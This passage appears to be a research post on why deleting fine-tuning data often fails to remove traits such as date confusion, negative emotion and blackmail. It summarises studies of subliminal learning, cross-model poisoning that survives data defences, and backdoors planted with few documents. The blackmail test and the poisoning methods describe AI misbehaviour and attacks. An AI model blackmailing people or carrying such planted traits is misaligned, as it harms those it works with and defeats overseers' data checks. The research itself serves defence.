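- **Negative emotion.** Testers repeatedly tell the model that it is wrong, and another model rates the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.
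- **Date confusion.** The model summarises documents dated 2026 and doubts that it is really 2026.
- **Blackmail.** In a contrived scenario, the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone.

The team took 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data and fine-tuned copies of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on different sets of answers. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote the original set, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote the others. A model that writes training answers is called a teacher, and a model trained on them is called a student. Since the prompts stayed the same, differences between the students should come from the answers.

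Date confusion and blackmail persisted in students trained on Gemini's answers but not in those trained on OLMo's original ones. Across the three newly generated sets, students tended to show more of a trait when their teacher did. Negative emotion, by contrast, depended little on the teacher but fell when the prompts changed.

| Hypothesis | Why filtering would fail | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
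| Simple generalisation | The filter misses mild examples, and the model generalises from them to obvious ones | Still possible for all three traits |
| Subliminal learning | Unrelated answers carry the trait when teacher and student began with the same weights | Unlikely, since date confusion and blackmail passed between models with different starting weights |
| Persona from pretraining | Some fine-tuning data identifies the model as Gemini, and it adopts the Gemini character it learned in pretraining | A simple version is unlikely because the three traits behaved differently |
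| Persona from fine-tuning | The remaining answers still imply an assistant that has the trait | Still possible for date confusion and blackmail |
| Underspecification | The fine-tuning prompts don't settle how to behave in the test, so the model falls back on pretraining | Not the main cause of date confusion or blackmail, but possible for negative emotion |
| Bad prompts | The choice of prompts causes the trait, however good the answers are | Not the main cause of date confusion or blackmail, but possible for negative emotion |
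| Fixed in pretraining | Any fine-tuning data would produce the trait | False for date confusion and blackmail; pretraining seems to contribute to negative emotion |

OLMo is a doubtful comparison for blackmail because it almost never notices the opportunity. But Gemini 3 Flash trained on OLMo's answers noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students did. It was also the least likely to act on it, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the difference.

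### Swapping worked and deleting did not

The team then looked for the answers responsible. For date confusion, they picked the 734 prompts for which either Gemini's or OLMo's answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers to those prompts and OLMo's to all the others produced date confusion, and the reverse combination removed it. By this test, Gemini's answers to the 734 prompts caused the trait. But when the team deleted those prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the rest, date confusion hardly changed.

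An invented calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose date confusion is a weighted average over the training answers, in which Gemini's answers count as 1 and OLMo's as 0. Each of the 734 date answers has weight 10, and each of the other 9,266 has weight 0.1.

| Date answers | Other answers | Date confusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | Gemini | 1 |
| OLMo | Gemini | 0.11 |
| Gemini | OLMo | 0.89 |
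| Deleted | Gemini | 1 |

While the date answers are in the data, they dominate the average. Once they are removed, nothing outweighs the weak influence of the other answers, which also all come from Gemini. Swapping the date answers instead of deleting them gives the model examples of the right behaviour, so it doesn't have to infer that behaviour from the rest of the data.

The team found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that led either model to role-play. They attribute Gemini's blackmail to its tendency to role-play. But almost every other swap they tried also affected blackmail. It increased even when they used Gemini's answers on just 89 prompts from a safety dataset where one of the models had refused, and OLMo's answers everywhere else. Because many subsets can cause blackmail, it is especially hard to prevent by deleting any one of them. However, the blackmail results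 were noisier than those for date confusion.

The experiments don't settle whether the remaining answers contain mild versions of the traits or imply a persona that has them. When the team mixed the two sets of answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini's answers, which they call mild evidence for a persona.

### Traits that no sample shows

A filter can look for mentions of dates or feelings, but training data can also pass on a trait without mentioning it. In Anthropic's experiments on subliminal learning, a teacher model that preferred a particular animal wrote sequences of numbers. A student that started from the same model and trained on those numbers came to prefer the animal too, even though the researchers had filtered out explicit references to the trait.

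*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* traces this effect to a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations. In the two open models studied, the teacher's instructions had much the same effect as adding such a vector, and the student learned a vector with a similar direction. A trait can therefore correspond to one clear direction inside the trained model even though a single training sample shows hardly any sign of it.

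Suppose 10,000 samples from a teacher score an average of 0.05 standard deviations higher along a trait's direction than ordinary samples. A random sample from the teacher would score higher than a random ordinary one only 51.4% of the time, so a filter based on this score would be close to useless. However, the average over all 10,000 samples is five standard errors above the ordinary average. Fine-tuning uses all the samples, so it could pick up a shift that is too small to flag any one of them.

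*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) adapted subliminal learning into a poisoning attack that works across different models. The attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one that paraphrased every sample. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) used the poisoned and clean datasets from *Phantom Transfer* to test whether researchers can find a trait that no document shows openly.

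The details of the results come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary, so they need some caution. Gemma 3 12B served as both teacher and student. The teacher was told to favour Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom while answering ordinary prompts. The dataset had 4,000 poisoned answers with explicit references filtered out, each paired with a clean answer.

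Without information about what the teacher favoured, a method called GradDiff recovered four themes: US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. These are close to the hidden preferences, which suggests that the answers contained faint traces of them. Another method, ActDiff, gave less clear labels. Judging by their names, GradDiff probably compares gradients and ActDiff activations. If so, this is another case where gradients revealed more.

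In another test, the researchers knew the trait and replaced 1% of the poisoned answers, about 40, with their clean counterparts. The table shows how often the student then mentioned the teacher's favourite. MAGIC is a data attribution method, and SwapMagic is the researchers' new version of it.

| Answers chosen by | Mention rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing replaced | 63% |
| Random choice | 61% |
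| LLM judge | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic | 31% |

Replacing 40 answers halved the effect, which suggests that some answers had much more influence than others, even though none showed the trait openly. But part of the benefit may come from adding clean answers, because replacing answers generally worked better than deleting them and also improved the results when the answers were chosen at random. The researchers call the task unrealistically favourable, and their first attempts in more realistic settings failed.

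A filter that looks for bad behaviour may also find nothing bad to remove. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, trained student models on answers from a model that favoured gambles and sometimes rationalised its choices. The students learned to rationalise too. This could happen even when the training dilemmas allowed either choice, so no answer broke a rule. Judging samples one at a time can also miss harmful combinations. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that poisoned samples with little effect by themselves can create a backdoor once clean, contrasting samples are added.

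### What the successful cases have in common

Removing data did work for some behaviours, including OLMo 2's compliance with harmful requests that set a word limit. The successes and failures differ in how concentrated the responsible data is, whether the behaviour was already in the model, and how narrow the behaviour is.

| Behaviour | Where the cause seems to lie | In the model before this training? | Effect of removal |
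| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complying when a harmful request sets a word limit (OLMo 2) | Largely in 8% of the preference pairs | No | 63% fewer harmful responses |
| Misalignment from financial advice (OLMo 3) | One source, half the data | No | None left with the best score |
| Refusal (OLMo 3) | Not in the coding data | Apparently not | Reduced |
| Validating feelings (OLMo 3) | Partly in unrelated samples | Apparently not | Little or none |
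| Both-sides answers (OLMo 3) | Coding data is enough | Apparently yes | Little or none |
| Date confusion (Gemini) | 7% of the answers, with the others as a backup | Not locked in | Almost none, though swapping worked |

The clearest difference between the cases where filtering worked and those where it failed is how concentrated the cause was in the data. Whether the behaviour was already present also matters, but validating feelings and date confusion survived filtering even though neither was established beforehand. How narrow a behaviour is seems a poor guide to whether filtering will remove it. Date confusion is very narrow, yet deleting the obvious samples hardly affected it. Emergent misalignment is broad, but its cause was easy to remove because it came from one kind of data. Kowal and colleagues had the same advantage when they tested Concept Influence on datasets that were half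 bad.

Before building a filter, a researcher can train a model on a part of the data that should be unrelated to the behaviour, to test whether the cause is spread across the data. If the behaviour still appears, removing the obvious samples probably won't prevent it. This check takes one extra training run and would have predicted most of Rosser and Lee's failures.

Removal by activation score has the same limit, because removing correctly flagged samples does not help if many unflagged ones have the same effect on the model. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor. If a training set held 5,000 such documents and an activation score flagged 95% of them with no false alarms, the remaining 250 could still be enough.

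Image classifiers' weakness to adversarial attacks may also have a cause that is spread across the training data. Durgule's ordinarily trained network failed on every attacked image, which is hard to explain by a small tail of the training set. Adversarial training is more like DeepMind's swaps than like removing data, because it replaces the original images with attacked versions that have correct labels. It helped Durgule's network far more than removing hard images helped the CIFAR-10 networks.
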